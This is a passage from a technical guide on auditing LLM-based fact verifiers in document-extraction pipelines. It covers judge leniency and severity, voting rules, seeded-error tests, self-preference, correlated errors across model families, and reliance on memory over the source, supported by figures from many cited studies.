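*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement of leniency. It had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled all the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

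The task was to judge code feedback. The judge has to work out what the program does, what the student intended and whether the suggested fix would work, and unlike a document verifier, it has no source passage to check. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many unsupported facts a document verifier would catch. The voting results are more useful, because many developers try to fix a lenient verifier by adding more verifiers.

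Majority voting doesn't correct leniency that the judges share. The majority rule in this study accepted feedback if at least eight of the 14 judges called it valid. If each judge caught 25% of invalid items independently of the others, seven or more would flag the same invalid item only about 4% of the time, so the vote would catch far fewer than a single judge. The majority actually caught 19.2%, because the judges tended to catch the same items. They also tended to miss the same items, and about 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, compared with 2% if their errors had been independent.

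A minority veto lets a few judges overrule the rest. Jain and colleagues got the best results by rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. This raised the share of invalid feedback caught to 30.9%, while 95.5% of the valid feedback still passed. The largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. (The majority's error was 14.8 points before the researchers repaired malformed verdicts. The rule needed eight votes for "valid", so a missing verdict worked like a vote against.)

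The veto's error in estimating the rate was small even though it missed most of the invalid feedback. Of the 5,973 items that people had labelled, 453 were invalid. The veto's two rates imply about 140 correct flags and 248 wrong ones. The total of 388 is fairly close to 453 only because the wrong flags made up for most of the misses. That may be good enough for estimating a rate, but using the veto to remove invalid items would leave more than two thirds of them in place.

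Jain and colleagues reduced the error further with a regression on human-labelled data. It uses the flag-rate equation, written for acceptances instead of flags, to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback from each of the 14 models, and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the 14 judges. Every judge assessed every model, which gives 196 observed acceptance rates for the estimate. Without human labels, the regression reproduced the judges' leniency and was off by up to 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback made it as accurate as the veto, and labels for five models cut the largest error to 1.2 points.

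That last figure makes the regression look somewhat better than it is. The researchers fitted it on five of the six labelled models and tested it on the sixth, so the "largest" error is the error on that one model, averaged over the six possible choices. The veto's 2.8 points is its worst error across all six models, but the researchers chose its threshold using the same labels, which favours the veto. Both remedies depended on human labels, and agreement between judges can't replace those labels because judges may agree for the wrong reasons. *VoirDire* (2026) gives the example of a shared preference for long or fluent answers, and argues that verdicts alone cannot reveal it. Detecting it requires changing an answer's length or style while keeping its content, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

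### Severity in a deployed system

MagicSchool AI, which makes teaching software, had the opposite problem. Its 21 automatic evaluators each look for one kind of failure in the software's output, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a truncated answer. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures over six months. A second model reviewed these flags and left 94% of them unconfirmed.

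The team then tested the evaluators on 2,482 invented classroom requests with ordinary model answers. The evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. After recalibration, they raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct. Wrong flags fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45.

The team made three changes. Most evaluators now run up to five times on each case and flag it only if every run does. Each evaluator now uses the model that best suits its task. The team also softened the rubrics, the instructions that define a failure, so that evaluators let judgement calls pass and, in some cases, flag a problem only if it dominates the answer. Rohlfs and colleagues believe the rubric changes made the most difference. On three evaluators, requiring three unanimous runs reduced flags by only about 40%, and four of the five evaluators that still run once also raised fewer flags.

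The improvement may be smaller on new cases, because the team chose its settings on the same 2,482 requests it used to measure it. The team also checked the 4,002 earlier flags partly with fixed rules but read all 88 later ones by hand.

Reading the flags measures precision but not how many failures the evaluators now miss. To check for misses, the team wrote 570 egregious failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. After recalibration, all 21 evaluators caught every failure written for them. This check can expose an instruction that has become far too lenient. For example, the team rejected a candidate rubric for student safety because it passed an answer that ignored a student's obvious distress.

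A set of obvious failures cannot show whether the evaluators miss subtle ones. Rohlfs and colleagues dropped borderline cases, and for most of the set they kept a case only if several language models also recognised the failure, so catching every case is much less surprising. Some of the sets were also small, and catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true capture rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues warn against reading the result as the share of all failures that the evaluators catch.

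The gap matters more for extracted facts, where a typical error is a single wrong digit or a missing condition. Suppose a fifth of the unsupported facts are egregious. A verifier that catches all of these but only 40% of the others would have a sensitivity of 100% on the egregious set but only 52% overall. Requiring an error to dominate the text would also be a mistake, since one wrong amount makes a fact unsupported.

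### Repeated runs

Language models can return different verdicts on the same fact, so a developer should run the verifier several times on the same few hundred facts and count how many verdicts change. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends this kind of check and treats large swings as a sign that the instruction is too ambiguous. The cardiology study also found that separate runs flagged different hallucinations.

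What repetition achieves depends on how the runs are combined and on how stable the errors are. In the example, suppose the verifier flags 340 of the 500 unsupported facts every time, flags 120 of them half the time, and never flags the remaining 40. Among the supported facts, it flags 287 every time and 376 half the time. A single run then gives the familiar 400 correct and 475 wrong flags on average. With three runs, the results are:

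| A fact counts as flagged if | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flag rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single run flags it | 400 | 475 | 8.75% | 46% |
| all three runs flag it | 355 | 334 | 6.9% | 52% |
| at least two of three flag it | 400 | 475 | 8.75% | 46% |
| at least one of three flags it | 445 | 616 | 10.6% | 42% |

Requiring every run to agree before flagging a fact reduces severity and increases leniency, while flagging a fact if any run does has the opposite effect. Taking the majority vote makes no difference here because the verifier is equally likely to flag or accept the unstable facts. None of these rules removes the 287 wrong flags that the verifier raises in every run or catches the 40 errors that it never flags. Fixing those requires a better instruction, better evidence or a different model.

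Upgrading the verifier's model can change its verdicts much more than repeating the same check does. At MagicSchool, the share of answers that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a single day because the vendor had upgraded the model behind the evaluator. Developers should therefore keep the model version fixed where the vendor allows it, and retest the verifier on a set of labelled facts after every upgrade.

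### Current error rates on source documents

Recent figures for verifiers that check text against a source come from LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) ran their commercial checker on all 29,320 test claims from the collection's 11 datasets. They founded the company that sells the checker, but they have published every verdict so that others can recalculate the score.

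GauntletScore combines three models from different providers. Readers A and B are decision models, which answer fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model. The first two columns of figures show how all four systems performed on a sample of 2,992 claims, averaged over the datasets. The last column applies the flag-rate equation to an extractor with a true hallucination rate of 5%.

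| System | Specificity | Sensitivity | Youden's J | Flag rate at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 0.57 | 13.4% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 0.56 | 13.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 0.59 | 23.3% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 0.60 | 20.5% |

All four verifiers catch at least two thirds of the unsupported claims, far more than the judges of code feedback did. But for an extractor that is right 95% of the time, their rejection of supported claims would be the bigger problem, since each would report at least two and a half times the true hallucination rate. These averages include some difficult datasets, and mistakes in the human labels probably make the verifiers look worse than they are, so they may well do better on an ordinary extraction task.

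The combined system's voting rule counts evidence against a claim only if two readers agree. Compared with Reader C alone, the combined system had 2.7 points higher specificity and 2.0 points lower sensitivity, so the rule mostly traded one kind of error for the other.

The same verifier can accept too readily on one kind of text and reject too readily on another. On AggreFact-CNN, which pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences, Reader A caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries and wrongly flagged about 13 of 501 supported ones. It flagged 6.1% of the summaries overall, although 10.2% were unsupported. On RAGTruth, a larger set of machine-written text, it flagged 12.8% of claims when 7.8% were unsupported. A verifier's published average error rates therefore can't replace testing it on the documents it will check.

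Splitting longer texts seems to make a verifier less lenient. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported news summaries. In eight of the 15 cases that it got right and Reader A got wrong, it found a single mistaken detail by checking the summary one sentence at a time. A pipeline that extracts single facts already has this advantage.

### Causes in extraction pipelines

**Missing evidence.** A verifier can't confirm a fact if it never receives the supporting passage. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested several ways of damaging the evidence. Removing the most relevant parts hurt accuracy more than removing parts at random, and subtly altering the evidence hurt it most. To estimate how many of a verifier's wrong flags come from missing evidence, an auditor can rerun it on 50 wrongly flagged facts, supplying the correct passage for each.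 If most of the flags disappear, the developers should fix the retrieval program before changing the instruction.

Sending the whole document avoids this problem, but the verifier may be less accurate on long documents. In the GauntletScore test, Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80% on documents of fewer than 200 words and 75% on those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets also differed between these groups, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

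A truncated table can make the verifier both reject correct facts and accept wrong ones. Suppose a table headed "€ thousands" lists 1,800 for bridge repairs. If the verifier receives only that row, it may reject the correct fact "€1.8 million" and accept the wrong fact "€1,800". The evidence for any cell should therefore include its row and column headings, the unit and any footnotes.

Reducto, a company that sells software for reading documents, tested how well language models check tables. It converted tables from real documents to HTML and rendered the HTML as images, so that each image matched its code. It then copied each of the 538 pairs, introduced one error into each copy, and gave both versions to seven models. The models reported errors in tables that had none. In one case, the image contained the word "Pre-Primany", but five models rejected the matching code because they read the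 word as "Pre-Primary".

Reducto, a vendor, ran this experiment on tables produced by its own software and described it in an article that also promotes its products. The company says that its method of splitting the check into separate questions greatly reduces false alarms, but gives no figure. Some of the tested errors concern only formatting, such as bold type, which rarely matters for extracted facts. However, the company has released the tables and instructions, and the misread typo is easy to test for. A verifier that silently corrects its source may flag a faithful copy and accept a fact that differs from the document.

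Verifiers often treat rounding as an error. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation* (2026), a study of claims drawn from large tables, found that Llama 3.3 70B frequently rejected claims containing any rounded number. The researchers changed the instruction to allow minor rounding, but rounding still caused most of the rejections by a second model, Qwen3.

Comparing numbers with a program instead worked poorly in GauntletScore. Among the claims its rule decided, the rule rejected 107 supported ones and 29 unsupported ones, about 0.5% of each class, so it did not distinguish the two. Simply telling the verifier to be relaxed about numbers is also risky, because models already have trouble with altered ones. *NumPert* (2025) found that controlled changes to the numbers in claims sharply reduced leading models' accuracy, and that warning the models about such changes restored only part of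 it. The instruction should therefore repeat the tolerance from the labelling rule and say how to treat boundaries, for example whether "more than 30%" supports "at least 30%".

**Forced verdicts.** *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes between evidence that supports a fact, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. A verifier that must answer yes or no has to accept or reject the undetermined facts. Accepting them makes it more lenient, and rejecting them may make it more severe. GauntletScore, for instance, has several confidence levels, but on the benchmark it counted only "Confirmed" claims as supported, so "Probably true" claims counted as unsupported.

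A better design has the verifier give one of three answers, including "undetermined", and then applies a fixed rule. If "supported" means supported by this source, an undetermined fact counts as unsupported when the verifier was given the whole source. If the verifier was given only a few passages, the pipeline should search again before counting the fact as a hallucination.

The wording of the verifier's instruction may demand a closer match than the developers intended. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), a model compared facts produced by language models with a reference list. In 7% of its explanations for finding no match, the model wrote that the fact was not explicitly stated, and it sometimes required nearly the same words as the reference. Giving the verifier two or three examples of acceptable paraphrases should help, as long as the examples don't come from the audited documents.

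The wording of the instruction also affects which errors the verifier notices. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared three instructions for finding faults in a chain of reasoning. All three found more than 75% of contradictions and invented statements, but they differed greatly in how many missing premises they found. A verifier told only to look for false statements may therefore accept "The contractor starts in June 2027" when the source makes the start conditional on a permit. Asking separately whether the fact has lost a condition targets this weakness without making the verifier stricter about everything else.

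### Seeding errors

A random audit finds few unsupported facts, so it can't say much about which kinds the verifier misses. Natural hallucinations are also unpredictable and expensive to label, which is why *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) and many other benchmarks insert errors deliberately. An auditor can do the same with facts that people have already labelled as supported:

1. Pick 100 supported facts at random, without regard to the verifier's verdicts.
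2. Make copies of each fact and change one thing in each copy.
3. Have a person confirm that the source supports the original and doesn't support the altered copy.
4. Shuffle the originals and copies, and run the verifier on each one separately, with its usual evidence and settings.
5. Calculate the share of flagged copies for each type of error, and the share of flagged originals.

The flagged copies measure sensitivity to each type of error, and the flagged originals measure severity. If the Mill Bridge notice says that work starts in June 2027 provided a river permit arrives in time, possible changes include:

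| Change | Original fact | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar number | The council set aside €1.8 million for the work. | The council set aside €1.3 million for the work. |
| Number from elsewhere in the source | The council set aside €1.8 million for the work. | The council set aside €0.3 million for the work. |
| Unit | The council set aside €1.8 million for the work. | The council set aside $1.8 million for the work. |
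| Name | The council approved the repair. | The contractor approved the repair. |
| Condition | The contractor starts in June 2027 if a river permit arrives in time. | The contractor starts in June 2027. |

A simple program can make many of these changes. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used one to test judges of mathematical reasoning. It made four altered copies of each of 720 solutions and kept the original as a control. Each wrong number was close to the right one, for example with two digits swapped or one digit changed. Because no language model rewrote the text, the judges could not identify the altered copies by a change in style.

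Comparing the verdicts in pairs gives more information than the two rates. Suppose the auditor alters a number in each of 100 facts and gets these results:

| | Altered copy flagged | Altered copy accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Original accepted** | 74 | 18 |
| **Original flagged** | 7 | 1 |

The sensitivity is 81% and the specificity is 92%. In seven pairs, however, the verifier flagged both versions, so those flags don't show that it detected the wrong number. Something else about those facts triggered them, perhaps a missing passage. The 18 pairs in which it accepted both versions are the ones to read for causes of leniency.

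Microsoft researchers ran a similar test on a verifier of answers about meetings. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, had GPT-5.2 introduce one error into each of 239 good answers, and confirmed that the passage cited against each error appeared in the transcript. The verifier, also based on GPT-5.2, then scored the altered answers. The exact intervals in the last column follow from the published counts:

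| Error | Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time or order | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Wrong speaker | 93 of 95 | 98% | 93% to 100% |
| Reversed claim | 55 of 58 | 95% | 86% to 99% |
| Invented detail | 15 of 18 | 83% | 59% to 96% |
| Changed number | 44 of 56 | 79% | 66% to 88% |

Overall, the verifier caught 91.6% of the errors, but this figure depends on the mix of error types, of which wrong speakers were the most common. If four fifths of a system's errors were wrong numbers and the rest were wrong names, the same verifier would catch about 82%.

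The test doesn't measure whether the verifier rejects too readily, because Khairy and colleagues started only from answers that it had already scored at 4 or 5 out of 5. This choice also weakens their conclusion that the verifier detected a drop in quality even when it missed the error. They infer this because all 20 answers with missed errors scored 4, but some of the originals may have scored 4 as well.

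Facts that have lost a condition deserve their own group in the test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, asked seven models to choose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall on 139 especially hard pairs, with 76% correct. But it was right on only 11 of the 30 pairs in which the worse answer left out an important qualification, where guessing would get about 15. The two best judges of omissions were among the three worst overall. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking one fact, and 30 pairs is a small sample, but a good average doesn't guarantee that a verifier will notice missing conditions.

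The unaltered facts need as much checking as the altered ones. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed a claim in the source passages, had models answer questions from the changed passages, and then asked judges to compare the answers with the original passages. The judges flagged some answers that did not contain the planted error. A reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none: 22 answers contained some other error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. Without that review, the judges would have seemed stricter than they were.

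### Why seeded errors may be easier to find

Seeded errors may make a verifier look less lenient than it is, especially if it tends to make the same mistakes as the extractor. Real errors usually occur where the source is confusing. The extractor may have mixed up two similar names, read the wrong column or missed a footnote, and the verifier has to read the same passage. A random change can land in a clear sentence, where it is easier to catch.

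Models can be much better at detecting inserted errors than real ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) asked models to mark the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 score of 0.64 on inserted errors but only 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 fell from 0.45 to 0.07. Finding the exact words in an image caption is harder than judging one extracted fact, so the gap for a document verifier may be much smaller, but we can't assume it is zero. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, found no obvious surface difference between its real and artificial errors, but it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, so it does not claim that the two are equivalent.

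A verifier's score on a seeded test also depends on which model wrote the errors. When Li and colleagues had a Claude model plant the errors instead of GPT-4o, the judges' accuracy fell by up to 40 points, even though the errors were rated equally subtle. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same for most types of error. Seeded tests are therefore better for comparing two instructions or finding a weak spot than for estimating how many real errors a verifier catches. Anyone correcting a hallucination rate should use the sensitivity from the audit, not the one from a seeded test.

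An auditor can make seeded errors more realistic by using wrong values that appear elsewhere in the document, a mistake a poor extractor might make. The auditor can also adapt Selvam and Ghosh's method by changing a copy of the source, running the extractor on it, and checking the resulting facts against the original. The errors then appear in the extractor's own wording. In their experiment, judges caught 85% of the answers that adopted only the false claim, but only 67% of those that included both the false claim and the true one.

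Real errors are still the best test material, and each audit provides a few more. The most valuable are unsupported facts that the verifier accepted and people later caught. A test set built only from errors the verifier correctly flagged would be a poor test of leniency, because the verifier can already catch them.

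## Testing whether the verifier shares the extractor's errors

A verifier and an extractor are often the same language model, or two models that learned from much of the same text. The verifier may then miss the very errors that the extractor tends to make. This can happen in three ways:

- The verifier favours text from its own model (self-preference) or from a related model by the same company (family preference).
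- The verifier accepts a plausible fact from memory, although the source doesn't state it. Suppose a notice about repairs to Tower Bridge in London leaves out the year the bridge opened. If an extractor attributes the year 1894 to the notice, the verifier may accept this because the bridge did open in 1894.
- The verifier misreads the passage in the same way as the extractor. If both overlook the heading "€ thousands" above a table, the extractor reports €1,800 instead of €1.8 million and the verifier accepts it.

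Each of these lowers the reported hallucination rate for some systems more than for others. Favouritism helps systems from the verifier's own family. Reliance on memory helps systems that add well-known facts to what they read. Shared misreading helps systems that make the same mistakes as the verifier. It also raises the reported rate for systems that read the source correctly, because a verifier that overlooks the heading will flag the correct €1.8 million.

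Suppose two extractors each have a true hallucination rate of 5%. On the first, the verifier has its usual sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, so it flags 8.75% of the facts. The second extractor belongs to the verifier's own model family. If the verifier's sensitivity there is only 60%, the flag rate falls to 7.75%. If its sensitivity stays at 80% but it wrongly flags 3% of the supported facts instead of 5%, the flag rate falls to 6.85%. A lower flag rate for the verifier's own family therefore doesn't show that the verifier is missing more errors, because fewer false alarms would also lower it. Fewer false alarms would make the comparison unfair to the first extractor but bring the second extractor's flag rate closer to its true hallucination rate.

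### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge that gives its own model's answers high scores may be right about them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 open-ended prompts and then judge each other's answers in pairs. The models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower (GPT-4o) to 90% higher (GLM-4-flash) than the other judges did. Because self-preference varies this much by judge, subtracting the same constant from every judge's scores would not correct for it.

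Comparing judges on the same answers removes much of the effect of answer quality, but it makes the other judges the standard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, their consensus has it too. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has a similar limitation, because its "gold" judgments come from three other language models.

A judge that can't solve a hard question may also prefer its own wrong answer only because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, and this can look like self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer minus how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from another model of comparable ability.

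Chance differences in small samples can also make a judge appear to favour its own model family. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) counted the top scores that two judges gave to two older models. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the top score to 48 of 74 answers from Claude v1 (65%) and 40 of 73 from GPT-4 (55%). GPT-4o mini gave it to 50 answers from each model (about 61%). Vossler and colleagues see these counts as a sign of family preference. But GPT-4o mini didn't favour GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's 10-point gap can easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

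The clearest evidence against a strong effect comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In this study, models judged selections instead of generated text, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Among selections of equal quality, the judges raised their scores for those labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as someone else's, whether or not the labels were true.

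Extracted facts are more like these selections than like essays. A database field or a single short sentence shows little of its author's style, so favouritism is probably a smaller problem for fact verifiers than for judges of long answers. Removing the extractor's name from the verifier's prompt is an easy precaution.

### Errors that models have in common

Even a verifier with no preference for its own family can miss the extractor's errors if both models find the same things difficult. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

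| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Comparing pairs of models with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with chance. After accounting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, by 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies.

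Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They underrated models that were more accurate. Kim and colleagues conclude that each combination of model and judge needs its own calibration against true answers.

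*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. In the study, 39 models answered 8,707 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, adjusted for the similarity that the two models' accuracy would predict. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

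Across all models, the correlation between a judge's scores and the scored model's similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of that reflects quality, because good models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Better answers alone can't explain the remaining association, which also appears across model families.

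In both studies, the judges relied on what they already knew. A document verifier is given the source, which should prevent some shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to document verification. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether a short text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each item was the majority vote of 100 people.

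All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The design-effect formula for facts from the same document also applies to votes on the same fact, and it shows that the nine votes are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes.

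Using models from different families barely helped. The average correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People disagreed on many of Kohli's items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

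Using a different model family made more of a difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Choosing a verifier from another family is therefore sensible, but much of the correlation remains. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern with ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Changing the family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

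### Memory in place of the source

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training. They took questions from four public collections and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. The judges then had to accept an answer that matched the altered reference and reject one that matched the original. For example, if the altered reference gives the number of University of California campuses as 126, a judge should accept 126 and reject the true number, 10.

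The table shows how often four of the 13 judges gave the right verdict on general questions (NQ-Open) and science questions (SciQ), when the altered reference was a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Accepts altered answer, NQ-Open | Accepts altered answer, SciQ | Rejects original answer, NQ-Open | Rejects original answer, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 14.0% | 91.7% | 85.5% |
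| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 47.1% | 64.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 94.4% | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

A verifier's memory can distort a hallucination rate in either direction. GPT-4o mostly rejected answers that the altered reference supported, which would make the rate too high. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen-3 rarely did that, but they still accepted some remembered answers that the reference contradicted, which would make the rate too low. With unaltered references, GPT-5 rejected 97.1% and 95.2% of the wrong answers, so the conflict with memory lowered its rejection rate by about three to five percentage points.

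A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the altered reference matched the answer it would give from memory, so the judges could do the task when memory didn't interfere. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o's accuracy was 37.3 points lower with the random altered references than with the originals. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the gap to 22.5 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 40.3.

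Many of the random replacements were absurd, which probably exaggerates the problem. With plausible wrong references, GPT-4o dropped 13.0 points and GPT-5 dropped 1.2. Lee and colleagues also caution that they tested only question answering, where a short reference gives a judge less evidence than a document would.

A verifier can also do well on a benchmark without using the source. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), every model beat chance on three collections of claims when given only the claim. Adding the correct evidence raised accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. High accuracy on well-known claims is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will check facts accurately against a confidential contract.

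A prompt may even direct the verifier to use its memory. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) prompts models for a verdict based on the provided information "and your internal knowledge". This suits a study of how models weigh provided information against memory, but a verifier of extracted facts should use only the source.

### Running the tests on a pipeline

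To test for a family effect, an auditor can have verifiers from two families check facts from extractors of the same two families, using human labels as the standard. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a crossed design of this kind for panels of judges. Suppose people have identified 100 unsupported facts from each extractor, and the verifiers flag this many:

| | Unsupported facts from extractor X | Unsupported facts from extractor Y |
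|---|---|---|
| Verifier X | 66 | 80 |
| Verifier Y | 78 | 76 |

Verifier X's catch rate is 14 points lower on extractor X's errors than on extractor Y's, while verifier Y's is two points higher. Extractor X's errors therefore aren't simply harder to spot. The 16-point difference between the two comparisons is the sum of the verifiers' family effects. A verifier from a third family can help show how the 16 points divide between the two verifiers.

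Even this difference could be due to chance. If the four counts are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 33 points, though it should be somewhat narrower in practice because both verifiers judge the same facts. At a hallucination rate of 5%, the auditor would need to label about 2,000 randomly chosen facts from each extractor to find 100 unsupported ones. The auditor should run the same comparison on supported facts, where favouritism would appear as fewer false alarms.

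A source-swap test checks for reliance on memory. The auditor picks facts that the verifier's model can state without any source, changes them wherever they occur in a copy of the document, and deletes them from a second copy. The correct verdicts for the Tower Bridge example are:

| Extracted fact | Notice gives 1894 | Notice gives 1896 | Notice gives no year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower Bridge opened in 1894. | Accept | Flag | Flag |
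| Tower Bridge opened in 1896. | Flag | Accept | Flag |

The last column matters most because a contradiction is easier to notice than an omission. A verifier may correctly flag 1894 when the notice gives 1896, yet accept 1894 when the notice gives no year. The auditor should make the same changes to obscure details, such as the budget for Mill Bridge. If the verifier makes more mistakes on the famous facts than on the obscure ones, it is probably relying on memory.

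The simplest test is to remove the source, or to replace it with an unrelated passage in case the verifier treats an empty field as a technical fault. The verifier should then flag every fact. If it accepts any, it can rely on memory or plausibility, but the test does not show that it does so when the source is present.

Removing the source is most useful for unsupported facts that the verifier accepted in the audit. If the verifier still accepts a fact without the source, memory is a likely cause. If it flags the fact, something in the passage probably misled it. The auditor can then ask the verifier's model to extract the same detail. If that model returns the same wrong value as the extractor, the two models share a misreading. Favouritism is more likely if the verdict changes when someone rewords the fact without changing its meaning.

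Developers can also train a verifier to depend more on its evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes one such method, REAL, and compares models' internal states when they answer from evidence and from general knowledge. When evidence was missing, the trained model's state moved less towards the general-knowledge state than the original model's did. On claims about climate change, however, both models stayed fairly close to the general-knowledge state.

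### Estimating the effects with a regression

With several verifiers and extractors, comparing the cells of a table by hand becomes difficult. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a regression that estimates all the effects together. For verdicts of "flagged" or "accepted", it has the form

log-odds of a flag = baseline + verifier effect + extractor effect + effect of this verifier with this extractor.

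The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of a flag divided by the probability of no flag. The verifier effect measures how often a verifier flags facts overall, and the extractor effect measures how often all graders flag an extractor's facts. The last term, called an interaction, measures what these two effects leave unexplained, such as a verifier flagging one extractor's facts less often than they predict. The regression includes people as additional graders, so their verdicts show how much of the difference between extractors is real.

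Dubois and colleagues mainly use scores from 1 to 10. Their regression places each answer on a continuous scale and estimates the cut-off points between adjacent scores. In their example, a human expert and two automatic graders score answers from two models, and each automatic grader comes from the same family as one of the models. Grader A scores model A higher than model B, even after the regression accounts for A's better answers. However, the uncertainty ranges partly overlap, so they say a firm conclusion would need more data. Because the data are simulated, the example illustrates the method but isn't evidence of self-preference in real models.

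The regression has two advantages over a table. It can include other possible causes, such as answer length or item difficulty. It can also group graders, for example into humans and language models, so that the estimate for a grader with few verdicts also uses verdicts from the rest of the group.

For a hallucination rate, the auditor should fit the regression separately to the facts people labelled supported and those they labelled unsupported. A single regression on all the facts would show that a verifier flags facts extracted by its own model family less often, but not whether this is because it misses more errors or raises fewer false alarms.

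### Why two verifiers that agree can both be wrong

Suppose a developer adds a second verifier to the example with 10,000 facts, with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first. If the two miss errors independently, both will miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the 500 unsupported facts, or 20. But suppose they actually miss the same 80:

| Verdicts on the 500 unsupported facts | If misses are independent | If both miss the same 80 |
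|---|---|---|
| Both flag the fact | 320 | 380 |
| Only one flags it | 160 | 40 |
| Neither flags it | 20 | 80 |
| Agreement between the verifiers | 68% | 92% |
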